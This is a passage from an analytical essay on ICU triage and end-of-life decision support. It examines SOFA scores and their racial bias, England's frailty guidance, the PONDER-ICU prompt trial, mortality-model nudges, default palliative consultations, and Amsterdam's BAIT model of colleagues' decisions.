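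It also shows that, at the seventh-day check, the rules would have taken ventilators from 42 patients whose scores were below 7 but had not improved. Nearly 79% of those patients survived. COVID-19 patients in this group typically spent ten days on a ventilator, while American patients in an earlier national sample had typically spent two. The schedule of two and five days suited illnesses with faster recovery. Moving the first check from the second day to the fifth would have increased the number of survivors under the rules by about half.

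French planners chose a longer interval before review, seven to ten days. Their protocol relied mainly on a patient's health before the illness, then on SOFA. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* (2023) found that the review consistently predicted later outcomes, and concluded that the protocol could save more lives if intensive care units were full. The American results show how much harm a badly timed review can do, but given the French findings, they are a poor argument against all triage by score.

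### Equal scores, unequal risks

The same triage score should mean the same risk of death for every group of patients. Miller and colleagues checked whether this was true of SOFA, using almost 112,000 admissions to 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In the highest-priority group under Pennsylvania's system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Within the same hospital, Black patients in that group had 35% lower odds of death than White patients, so the score was overstating their risk.

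Creatinine is the most likely cause. Healthy kidneys clear it from the blood, so a high level suggests kidney failure. But Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Suppose two people have equally good kidneys and creatinine levels of 1.1 and 1.2. The second gets an extra SOFA point. If that point raises the total from 5 to 6, the patient drops from first to second priority in Pennsylvania.

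SOFA also scores a long-standing kidney problem the same as a new one. In this study, 20% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score. The clotting score had the opposite error, with Black patients having 9% higher odds of death than White patients with the same score. The scores for the other four organs showed no significant difference.

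Age explains part of the gap, because the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA doesn't include age. But the difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. In the validation group of *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients would die, and 12.0% did. Adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%. The gap was larger for Hispanic patients. SOFA predicted that 13.2% would die, SOFA with age predicted 11.9%, and 8.9% died.

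Other studies had similar results. Deepshikha Ashana, one of Miller's co-authors, led another 2021 study, of patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure, and found that two common severity scores were less well calibrated for Black patients. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found that SOFA, APACHE IVa and a third score predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, with the largest errors for Black and Hispanic patients.

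To estimate how many people this would have harmed, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients until Black and White patients who qualified for treatment had the same average death rate, which took about two SOFA points. By this measure, Pennsylvania's system would have wrongly lowered the priority of 15.6% of Black patients in a severe shortage, and Maryland's system 6.5%. In a mild shortage, the Pennsylvania figure was 2.3%, but that was more than half of the Black patients the system would have excluded.

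The 15.6% may be too high, because a group's average includes patients in little danger. Among Black patients with scores of 6 to 8, 10.9% died. That rate was lower than for White patients with the same scores (12.4%) but far higher than for the typical White patient in the top group. Some of the patients counted as wrongly deprioritised may therefore have had a higher risk of death than the White patients ahead of them. The error is well established, but its size depends on how equal treatment is defined.

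### When the score is right and the result is still unequal

Even an accurate score can disadvantage Black patients if they arrive sicker. Among 2,320 patients admitted with COVID-19 to a Connecticut hospital system, Black patients had greater odds than White patients of a SOFA score of 6 or more, according to *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. A rule that favours the healthiest will further disadvantage people made sicker by poverty or worse medical care.

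Six Boston-area hospitals scored intensive care patients in the spring of 2020 in case they ran out of beds. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 498 of these patients. The Massachusetts system placed 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of everyone else in the lowest-priority group. It ranked patients' risks about equally well for both races, and tests found no significant miscalibration in either.

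The difference depends on 12 Black patients, and with one fewer it would not have been statistically significant. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021) found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients in two other American hospitals. But equal shares in each priority group do not prove that a score is fair. Miller and colleagues point out that the study did not compare survival by race among patients with the same priority. In their own data, the two races had almost identical scores, and the error appeared only when they looked at deaths.

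### Revisions, lotteries and unmeasured bias

Massachusetts published its guidelines on 7 April 2020. Advocates objected that points for chronic illness would count against Black patients and disabled people, who are more likely to have it. Two weeks later the state replaced those points with the doctor's estimate of whether the patient would survive one year and five years.

That change removed the list of diseases but brought back the judgment of individual doctors, who disagree widely about prognosis. It may also have addressed the wrong problem. Riviello and colleagues found a significant racial difference only in the combined score, not in the SOFA, chronic illness or life expectancy points taken separately.

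A lottery would avoid judging patients at all. Riviello's team simulated one for the 244 patients in their study who had needed ventilators. With a shortage of 140 ventilators, the priority score would have caused 76 extra deaths and a lottery 88, a difference that could have been due to chance. With a shortage of 30, the score would have caused 8 and the lottery 23, although the survival rate implied by the first lottery suggests about 19 for the second. The score led to fewer deaths in both cases, but when only the highest-priority patients got ventilators, it caused extra deaths among 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others. The lottery did not consistently do better for any racial group.

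Other proposals would keep the score but limit its effect. A hospital could reserve some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and use the score only within each group, or use a measure of social disadvantage to break ties. If a fairer distribution would save fewer lives, either method would require officials to say openly how many lives they would give up for it.

*Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, from Disability Covid Chronicles, discusses an article in which Harald Schmidt, Dorothy Roberts and Amaka Eneanya argued against treating SOFA rankings as objective. The evidence supports them, but dropping the score would not remove the bias, because someone would still have to choose between patients. Researchers could at least measure the score's errors, as with the Riyadh program, which they can rarely do for a doctor who quietly expects less of some patients.

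This is a good argument for recording scores and checking them by race, but a weaker one for obeying them, because a biased cut-off, like a badly placed one in the Riyadh program, would harm patients in every hospital that used it. A hospital could record the score, let a triage officer depart from it for a stated reason, and publish the results for each racial group.

### SOFA-2

In 2025 researchers published SOFA-2, a revision of SOFA based on more than three million admissions. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (2026), it adds newer drugs and devices, resets the cut-offs to match current death rates, and allows substitute measurements when the usual ones are missing. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) reports that the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79.

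The revision does not solve the main problems with triage. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026) notes that SOFA still does not distinguish long-standing organ disease from new failure, so a patient with chronic kidney disease would still lose priority. Better cut-offs may improve the average prediction without making it equally accurate for Black and White patients. Most patients with a pneumonia that mainly attacks the lungs would still have similar scores.

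States also can't replace SOFA with SOFA-2 in their old plans and keep the same cut-offs. Some patients score higher on SOFA-2 than on SOFA and others lower, so a cut-off of 11 would exclude different people. Each plan would need new cut-offs, tested separately for each racial group.

### England and the Clinical Frailty Scale

England's best-known pandemic score measured frailty rather than organ failure. On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, told hospitals to assess every adult on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), based mainly on how much help someone needed in daily life before falling ill. Doctors were to consider patients who scored below 5 likely candidates for intensive care, and to question whether it was appropriate for those who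 scored 5 or above.

Doctors had developed the scale for older people, in whom needing help with shopping or washing often means the whole body is failing. A 30-year-old with a learning disability may need the same help all their life and have a healthy heart and lungs. Under the guidance, doctors would give this person the same score as a frail older person, and so have the same reason to doubt whether to offer intensive care.

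Disability groups protested and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On 25 March, NICE amended the guidance, telling doctors to stop using the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually.

The error took only five days to correct because it was published, so anyone could read the cut-off and work out whom it would harm. Decisions about resuscitation were much harder to see. That spring, families and care homes reported that doctors had placed do-not-resuscitate decisions on whole groups of people, such as all the residents of a home, without asking them. The government asked the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, to investigate.

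The commission reported in March 2021, a year after the guidance. Care providers had told it of 9,679 do-not-resuscitate decisions made since the pandemic began, and said nobody had discussed 508 of them (5%) with the person, a relative or a carer. The providers may not always have known what a doctor had discussed. Some providers also said the people in their care had been subject to blanket decisions.

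A blanket decision could plausibly also keep someone out of intensive care, as the Californian hospitals with many early do-not-resuscitate orders suggest. Such a decision did not require a frailty score, and nobody had published a rule that a lawyer could challenge.

### Who actually got the beds

Hospitals seem to have used formal scores to decide very few cases. The Boston hospitals never used theirs, because they opened enough extra beds and found enough ventilators. The three New York hospitals in the smaller simulation also avoided rationing by finding other ways to ventilate patients and rearranging staff. There is only one documented case of a New York City hospital rationing a ventilator under the state's exclusion criteria during the first surge. Alaska and Idaho later activated standards that explicitly allowed hospitals to ration ventilators, but activation alone does not show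 how many patients hospitals turned away because of a score.

Hospitals may have withheld ventilators more often than was documented, since they were unlikely to want to publicise it. Even so, the triage system of colour codes, officers and appeals went mostly unused in the emergency it was meant for.

Hospitals rationed care in less formal ways. Riviello and colleagues mention that doctors in Boston were already admitting only the most severely ill patients to intensive care, and putting people on ventilators only after other treatments had failed. Waiting may have been good care for some patients, but it also meant that people who would ordinarily have had an intensive care bed stayed on a ward, and no triage officer reviewed their cases.

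Spreading staff more thinly is another form of rationing. In the Ontario plan, two intensive care nurses would supervise three less specialised nurses, and together with a doctor and a respiratory therapist they would look after eight to ten patients. Normally, four intensive care nurses might look after five patients. Everyone gets a bed, but each patient gets less attention from intensive care nurses, and any resulting deaths would be recorded as deaths from the disease.

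Geography and money also mattered, because a triage score can compare only the patients a hospital has agreed to consider. Miller and colleagues doubted that hospitals would share beds freely in a crisis, and cited a newspaper report that some in California had refused, for financial reasons, to accept COVID-19 patients from other hospitals. A patient with a SOFA score of 5, who would have had the highest priority in every state plan, might still have been left waiting in a full hospital.

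## An electronic prompt to state a prognosis and offer comfort care

SUPPORT gave American doctors forecasts of their patients' survival, but care hardly changed. In 2018 Katherine Courtright, Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing whether asking doctors questions would change care more. They added prompts to the electronic records of ten North Carolina hospitals for doctors to state their own prognosis or say whether they had offered care aimed only at comfort. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* reports the results of the trial, known as PONDER-ICU.

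Both prompts were nudges. In behavioural economics, a nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or making them much harder or more expensive to choose.

### Two questions on a screen

The trial covered 3,500 admissions to 17 intensive care units between February 2018 and October 2020. Every patient had a serious chronic illness, such as heart failure, dementia or cancer, and had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Software selected patients using these criteria rather than a calculated risk of death.

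The first prompt asked whether the doctor expected the patient to be alive in six months and, if so, how well the patient would function then. Doctors who recorded an answer didn't have to tell anyone. The second asked whether the doctor had offered the patient or family comfort-focused care as an alternative, and if not, why not. Answering was optional, and any answers went into the patient's chart.

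ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions With Electronic Records in the ICU Trial* describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. All ten hospitals began with at least five months of usual care. They then adopted one of the prompts, two hospitals at a time in random order, and added the other 12 months later. The hospitals still giving usual care showed how practice was changing without the prompts, which the 1990 French study of survival estimates could not show.

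A weakness of the design, though, is that no hospital was still working without a prompt when COVID-19 arrived, and comparisons between the pandemic months and usual care therefore rest on statistical adjustment. Every hospital was to spend 12 months with one prompt and at least four months with both, so on that schedule the last hospitals left usual care around the middle of 2019.

### What changed

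Doctors completed the prompts for 75% of patients, a high rate for an electronic alert. Courtright said on the GeriPal podcast that hospital computing staff often warn her team to expect about 10%.

The main outcome was length of hospital stay. The investigators counted each death as a very long stay so that earlier deaths could not make the prompts look effective. Neither prompt changed length of stay, and this result held when deaths were counted differently. About 36% of patients died in hospital, with no detectable difference between the groups.

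The prompt about comfort care did seem to have some effect. With it, hospitals discharged 10.9% of patients to hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care. After adjustment, the difference was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 10. Doctors also wrote comfort-care orders after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. Courtright told Smith that the share of patients with such orders did not rise, so the prompt apparently brought forward decisions that doctors and families would have made anyway.

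With both prompts, 8.9% of patients went to hospice. The adjusted difference was again 6 points, but with an interval from 0 to 12. The raw difference was only 1.6 points, so most of this estimate comes from the adjustment. The prognosis prompt alone did not change anything the investigators measured.

The trial had 22 secondary outcomes, and 20 of them did not change. Comparing three groups with usual care on 22 outcomes takes 66 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance if the prompts did nothing. The trial reported three significant differences. But all three were in the direction the comfort-care prompt was designed to encourage, and all were in groups that had that prompt. Courtright conceded to Smith that the criticism was fair, but argued that the link between the prompt and these two outcomes was easy to explain. The effect is probably real, but a second trial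 is needed to confirm it.

### Why recording a prognosis was not enough

The investigators had expected the first prompt to work by redirecting attention. Intensive care doctors constantly watch blood pressures and heart rates, and a question about the next six months might make them think further ahead. In an earlier study at Johns Hopkins, doctors who focused on a hypothetical patient's prognosis had been more willing to offer comfort care.

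The Johns Hopkins team then tried a more realistic test. *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings* describes how 116 intensive care doctors read the record of an imaginary 81-year-old with an 88% risk of death, then met an actor playing the patient's daughter. Focusing on prognosis made no difference, according to Courtright, but PONDER-ICU was already well under way when this result appeared.

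The null result is less surprising given the results of SUPPORT. The prompt gave doctors no new information, since the estimate was their own, and it required nothing further once they had recorded it. As in the Philadelphia study, doctors were probably already thinking about the prognosis but not discussing it with the family.

The second prompt named the missing step and asked the doctor to explain why it had been left out. Jaspal Singh, who led the trial's work at the hospitals, told Smith that many doctors had wanted to have these conversations but felt they lacked the time, the skill or the permission. Some of the smaller hospitals had no intensive care specialists. Singh recalled explaining the prompt to doctors who were surprised to learn that they could act on a poor prognosis. His explanations may have caused some of the effect attributed to the prompt in the trial.

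These findings do not show that information is useless, because PONDER-ICU did not test giving doctors an outside estimate of the prognosis. A doctor who wrongly expects a patient to recover will record that expectation and carry on, and only an outside estimate could reveal the mistake.

### Pressure, costs and the investigators' defence

*Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care*, published in PulmCCM, a newsletter for lung and intensive care specialists, attacked the trial. It objected that the prompt reappeared with every order a doctor placed until the doctor answered it. (Singh remembered it as appearing about once a day.) A doctor treating a 50-year-old with heart failure would be under pressure to explain, in a note that colleagues could read, why they had not offered to withdraw life support. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent, and nobody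 had measured the effect on doctors' morale or on their relationships with families.

PulmCCM also suspected a financial motive for the prompts. Atrium Health, which ran the hospitals, was a $10 billion business that had sued thousands of patients over medical debts. The foundation that paid for the trial says it wants to combat "low-value care".

The investigators' statements partly support this suspicion. Their registered hypothesis was that outcomes would improve "without raising costs", which is different from a plan to cut them. But Halpern told Smith that they chose length of stay as an outcome partly because shorter stays were then the business case for palliative care, which treats symptoms and helps seriously ill patients with decisions. A shorter stay would please both the hospital's chief executive and patients who wanted to go home. He and Courtright have since sworn never to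 use that outcome in a palliative care trial again, because too many other things affect when a patient leaves.

The prompts did not shorten stays, and Atrium removed them when the trial ended, so it is hard to argue that they succeeded in saving money. This does not fully answer PulmCCM, because a doctor who sees such a prompt cannot know whether the hospital put it there for the patient's sake or its own.

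The investigators did not reply to PulmCCM directly, but they defended the prompts in the interview. Professional societies already recommend offering comfort care to such patients on an equal footing with life support. Halpern argued that hospitals could reasonably adopt the prompts on modest evidence because they cost almost nothing and had shown no sign of harm. He added that hospitals cannot avoid nudging, and that most existing nudges favour aggressive treatment.

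His last argument is the best. A patient on a ventilator stays on it until somebody decides otherwise, so removing the prompt does not leave the doctor in a neutral position. But the prompt was not neutral either, because it asked doctors who had not offered comfort care for a reason but did not ask those who had offered it whether the family had also heard the case for continuing treatment.

The claim about harm is weaker. PAIR Center's *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions with Electronic Records in the ICU*, the investigators' own summary, concludes that the prompt improved care for patients "who ultimately would not have survived". Unchanged mortality is consistent with that, but the completion figures imply about 2,300 admissions with a prompt and 1,200 without, so the margin of error on the difference in death rates is at least 3 percentage points. If the prompts had caused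 one extra death per hundred patients, the trial would almost certainly not have detected it.

PulmCCM was also right that a diagnosis and two days on a ventilator are a crude way to choose patients. Nearly two-thirds of the patients chosen this way left hospital alive. But Courtright said that more than half had died within six months. A conversation about comfort care is reasonable at that level of risk, as long as it really is an offer.

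### Letting a predicted death trigger the prompt

A mortality model can choose the patients more precisely. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested this in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. Each week an algorithm estimated every patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Doctors received a list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. The list described them as people who might benefit from a conversation about their illness and their goals. Doctors also got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out. A weekly email compared how many of these conversations each doctor and their colleagues had held. This is a milder use of peer comparison than the newer Amsterdam system, which shows doctors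 what their colleagues would decide.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks. Serious illness conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients. Among patients who died, the share given cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, although the fall among high-risk patients alone could have been due to chance. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change.

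Of the 2,261 patients the algorithm classed as high-risk, 35% had died by the end of the study. If that label were treated as a prediction of death, 65% of the predictions would have been wrong, and the algorithm would have wrongly predicted death for about 8% of all survivors. Such an error rate would rule out using it to decide whether to withdraw treatment. In this study, a false alarm meant only that someone with a fairly serious cancer had an early conversation about it, so frequent errors were tolerable, as with the discharge model at Guy's.

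It is unclear how much the algorithm contributed beyond choosing the names on the list. Conversations also tripled among patients it had not classed as high-risk, from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. Manz and colleagues could not separate the effects of the list, the emails and the texts, and thought sending reminders by default might have mattered most. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial with 4,450 patients, found that prompting both doctors and patients brought only a marginal improvement over a comparison group that already had an active programme. Yet mortality prediction remains the most studied use of machine learning in this field, according to the 2026 review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*.

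*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges aimed at clinicians. Nudges roughly tripled the odds that a patient's record contained a discussion of treatment goals (odds ratio 3.30). The odds ratio was 2.20 in the randomised trials and 1.89 for nudges without training or other help. None of the five studies that measured length of stay found a change. Poco and colleagues rated none of the randomised trials as having a low risk of bias, and they warned that a record of a discussion does not show that the discussion was good.

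### Ordering a consultation by default

A default goes further than a prompt because it takes effect unless the doctor acts. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of automatic orders for palliative care consultations at 11 American hospitals. The trial ran from 2016 to 2018, overlapping with the start of PONDER-ICU, and covered patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Doctors could cancel the orders, but they cancelled fewer than 10%, according to the National Institute on Aging, which helped to fund the trial.

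Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that with automatic orders, palliative care consultations rose from 16.6% of patients to 43.9%, but the typical stay hardly changed, from 5 days to 4.9. More than half of the patients with an automatic order never saw a specialist, perhaps because there were too few specialists. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* reports that more patients went to hospice. PulmCCM argued that the orders had overwhelmed the palliative care teams and achieved little.

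*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in 15 Tennessee cancer clinics. An algorithm based on national guidelines, not a machine-learning forecast of death, identified patients with advanced disease. In some of the clinics, the default was for a nurse to telephone these patients and offer a palliative care visit. Doctors could opt out within 48 hours but were asked to explain why. In the clinics with the default, 44% of patients had a visit, compared with 8% in the others.

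Among patients who died, 6 of 92 in the prompt group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 under usual care. Parikh and colleagues found no change in late referrals to hospice. They also found no improvement in quality of life, though fewer than 80 patients completed the follow-up questions.

### Informing a doctor and setting a default

PONDER-ICU's second prompt falls between a forecast, which can change care only if somebody believes it and acts on it, and a default, which changes care when nobody does anything. A doctor who ignored the prompt left the patient's treatment as it was, but had to put up with being asked again.

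The default carries more moral weight than the forecast. When doctors leave 90% of automatic orders in place, some agree with the order and others have not thought about it, and the records don't show which. The person who wrote the default has in effect decided for the second group, usually without having met the patients. A forecast can also do harm, as the experiment with hopeless scores for brain haemorrhage suggests, but a doctor who reads one still has to choose what to do.

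Defaults can even shape what patients appear to want. Halpern described two randomised trials in which seriously ill people filled in forms about their future care. Some forms had comfort care already ticked and others had life-extending treatment, and many people kept the option already ticked. When the researchers explained this afterwards, almost nobody changed their answer. Halpern took this to mean that people often have no settled preference about such things. If so, a form can create a wish that doctors later cite as their reason for stopping a ventilator.

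Intensive care doctors are uneasy about this kind of influence even when they use it themselves. *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (Soled, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 54 of them in Boston about nudging patients and families. Most regarded nudging as a natural part of the job, and one thought it would be unethical not to guide people through such decisions. But most also had ethical concerns, and several said that a doctor who believes one option is best should say so openly. Unlike a nudge, an open recommendation gives the family a chance to ask for the reasons behind it. A family in North Carolina would probably not have known that a prompt was behind the doctor's offer.

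How much justification a default needs depends on what happens if nobody changes it. In Tennessee, 37% of the patients whose doctors let the referral stand did not agree to a visit, so the default left them a real choice. A hospital can defend such a default if it publishes the rule and its reasons, and has enough staff to keep the appointments it makes. A default that stopped a ventilator unless somebody objected would be indefensible even with a far better forecast, because an unconscious patient can't opt out and a doctor might fail to object only because they were busy.

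## An Amsterdam system that shows what colleagues would decide

A newer system from Amsterdam shows doctors how their colleagues would probably judge a patient, whereas the prompts in North Carolina asked for the doctors' own judgment. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page where an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) enters twelve facts and forecasts about a patient. The page gives the percentages of intensivists who would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. In the published example, 9% would continue life support.

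The Amsterdam model uses only doctors' choices about hypothetical patients, whereas APACHE, the Riyadh program and SUPPORT's model all used data on what happened to real ones. Its method, discrete choice analysis, comes from economics, where researchers use it to predict what consumers or citizens will choose. Councyl, a company spun off from Delft University of Technology, adapted it to expert decisions under the name behavioural artificial intelligence technology (BAIT). Four of the paper's eleven authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

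### Twenty-five invented patients

Six intensivists from a university hospital and a large teaching hospital in Amsterdam met specialists in choice modelling to list the criteria they thought doctors used. They tested a first set of cases, which described each patient in prose, on 23 doctors. In response to the doctors' comments, they rewrote the cases as simple lists of the criteria. Software chose the medically plausible combinations of criteria that would reveal the most about how doctors weigh them.

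From December 2023, the team invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in the specialty) to decide 25 cases each. Twenty-six intensivists and 10 fellows finished, which gave 900 decisions.

The criteria included age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, current suffering, whether the patient was getting worse or merely not improving, and how much longer the patient would need intensive care. Five more described the lasting damage doctors expected to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion. The last was whether the patient or family would find the expected disabilities acceptable.

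The list omits the diagnosis and the chance of survival. In the Level of Care study, an estimated chance of survival below 10% was one of the strongest predictors that a doctor would withdraw the ventilator. The Amsterdam cases instead describe the patient's condition after intensive care, as if the patient were certain to survive.

### Working out the percentages

The model is a multinomial logistic regression, which extends the equation behind APACHE to more than two possible answers. It gives continuing treatment a total, C, and the one-week trial a total, T. Withdrawal always has a total of 0. Each criterion has levels numbered from 0, and each step up adds or subtracts a fixed weight. The predicted shares are then

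continue = e^C / (1 + e^C + e^T)

trial = e^T / (1 + e^C + e^T)

withdraw = 1 / (1 + e^C + e^T)

The table applies the published weights to a hypothetical 70-year-old.

| Criterion | Patient | Steps | Added to C | Added to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Age (40, 55, 70 or 85) | 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty before admission | 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy before admission | over 5 years | 2 | 0.974 | 0.682 |
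| Clinical course | not improving | 1 | 1.250 | 0.282 |
| Expected heart damage | slight limitation | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Expected lung damage | moderate | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Expected neurological disability | slight to moderate | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| Other five criteria | lowest level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.845 | 1.379 |

Since e^1.845 is 6.33 and e^1.379 is 3.97, the three shares are 6.33, 3.97 and 1, each divided by their sum, 11.30. The page would show that 56% of colleagues would continue, 35% would continue for a week and 9% would withdraw. It would also colour each criterion green if it favours continuing and red if it favours stopping, with a stronger colour for a larger effect.

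### Age against the patient's values

Each additional 15 years of age subtracts 1.85 from C, which multiplies the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it by e^−1.85, or 0.16 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). If the expected disabilities are "most likely unacceptable" to the patient or family instead of "possibly acceptable", the odds are multiplied by 0.04, about the same effect as being 27 years older. But the invented patients' ages spanned 45 years, so age could change the result more than any other criterion, and Thoral and colleagues rank it first.

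Changing only age and values in the example gives these predictions.

| Patient | Expected disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Aged 70 | most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Aged 85 | possibly acceptable | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 40 | most likely unacceptable | 66% | 27% | 7% |

In the last two rows, the model predicts that two-thirds of doctors would continue treating a 40-year-old who would probably find the result unacceptable, but that fewer than a third would continue without a time limit for an 85-year-old who might accept it.

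This does not prove that the doctors valued youth above patients' wishes, because the values criterion had only two levels, and neither was a clear request to continue treatment or a clear refusal. The pilot had used firmer levels, acceptable and unacceptable, with one in between. Values might have outweighed age if the final cases had included an explicit refusal.

Age may also have stood in for information that the cases left out. A doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis or the chance of survival can reasonably assume that an 85-year-old is less likely to recover. The longest life expectancy on the list was "more than five years", which could describe both an 85-year-old and a younger patient who might live another 40 years. In the Level of Care study, where researchers recorded doctors' survival estimates, age was not among the strongest determinants of withdrawal.

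Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more than it did. They suggest that doctors use frailty to decide whom to admit, and then use age to judge how much treatment is proportionate. If so, some of the weight on age reflects a moral judgment, and a doctor who sees a red bar beside the age "85" can't tell how much of that weight does.

The figure of 0.16 is also an average. In supplementary tests, Thoral and colleagues found that the effects of age, life expectancy, lung damage and kidney damage differed from step to step. They kept equal steps because this made the model easier to interpret.

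### What the percentage leaves out

The model fits well by the usual standard for choice experiments. Its McFadden's ρ² is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The published figures imply that the model typically assigned a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. The twelve criteria therefore leave much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained.

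The unexplained part includes both disagreement between doctors and inconsistency within each doctor, and the model can't separate the two because it gives everyone the same weights. A figure of 9% could mean that one doctor in eleven would reliably continue, or that any of them would continue in about one such case out of eleven. In the first situation, but not the second, a few colleagues have a considered view that the others ought to hear.

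The main model also pools intensivists and fellows, although the two groups' choices differed significantly overall. Frailty was the only individual criterion on which they clearly differed. Each step in frailty halved the odds of continuing among intensivists but cut them by about 95% among fellows. In the example, moving from the least to the most frail level lowers the share who would continue from 68% to 38% among intensivists and from 82% to 10% among fellows. At the most frail level, most fellows would choose the one-week trial instead.

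Fellows may rely more on a formal frailty score because they have less experience. But most of their other weights were larger too, which can happen when a group answers more consistently. Ten people are also very few for a model with 26 weights and constants. An intensivist who consults the system should at least know that more than a quarter of the "colleagues" were trainees.

The doctor using the system also supplies the forecasts. If that doctor expects the 70-year-old's heart and lungs to recover one step less well, the share of colleagues who would continue treatment falls from 56% to 19%, and the share who would withdraw it rises from 9% to 26%. Colleagues will therefore seem to agree with a pessimistic doctor. Real colleagues might dispute the forecast, and they would often be right to, since doctors in Philadelphia were poor at predicting how well survivors would think and remember.

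### Learning from choices instead of outcomes

The 24 patients who went home from the Glasgow hospital showed that the Riyadh program's predictions about them were wrong. A patient's recovery could not show that the Amsterdam system was wrong, because it does not predict survival. Researchers could ask colleagues about real cases and show that the system predicts their decisions incorrectly. But if it predicts that 91% would not continue, and 91% would not, the prediction is correct even if all of them are mistaken about the patient's chances.

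Amsterdam's university hospital also has Pacmed Critical, a system that predicts outcomes. It estimates the risk that a patient will return to intensive care or die unexpectedly within seven days of leaving it, according to ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge*. Patrick Thoral called it "a kind of second opinion" in NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world’s first* (2022). Staff can find out within a week that a forecast was too optimistic, because the patient comes back, but they would get no such correction after withdrawing a ventilator on colleagues' advice.

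Training a model on doctors' choices about invented patients avoids one problem with hospital records, where deaths that follow the withdrawal of treatment can be mistaken for deaths that treatment could not have prevented. But if the doctors had become too pessimistic from treating real patients, the model's weights would reflect that pessimism.

In *BAIT*, the paper that introduced the method, Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) acknowledged this danger, warning that experts' misjudgments in the experiment could carry over into later decisions and that a small local group risked tunnel vision. Their main safeguard was to distinguish BAIT, which predicts what a pool of experts would do, from guidelines, which prescribe what a doctor should do.

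That distinction is clear in theory but harder to maintain in a hospital. Dutch law lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile, but futility has no uniform definition. Thoral and colleagues note that many medical societies, and the associated law, leave what counts as futile to the professional standard. If that standard is roughly what competent colleagues would do, a screen showing that 91% would not continue treatment is evidence of it. A doctor who agrees can cite the figure to a family or a court, and one who disagrees has to explain why, so a description of local habit becomes a norm without anyone having argued for it.

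Vierhout (2024) raised a similar concern in a thesis on moral decision-making AI, arguing that BAIT could make moral decisions conservative if people treated it as a norm, and more so if they used it to justify themselves. Ten Broeke and colleagues proposed adding each real decision to the model, which could strengthen the effect. Suppose 70% of doctors would withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, and half of the rest go along with the majority once they see that figure. Withdrawals would rise to 85%, then to about 93% if the model were updated and half of the remaining doctors did the same. The model would look more and more accurate, although nobody had learned anything new about the patients.

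Thoral and colleagues accept that their system may reinforce majority opinion. They hope to limit this by showing percentages instead of a recommendation, and they ask doctors to take minority views into account. The paper does not report an experiment on how far doctors would follow such a percentage.

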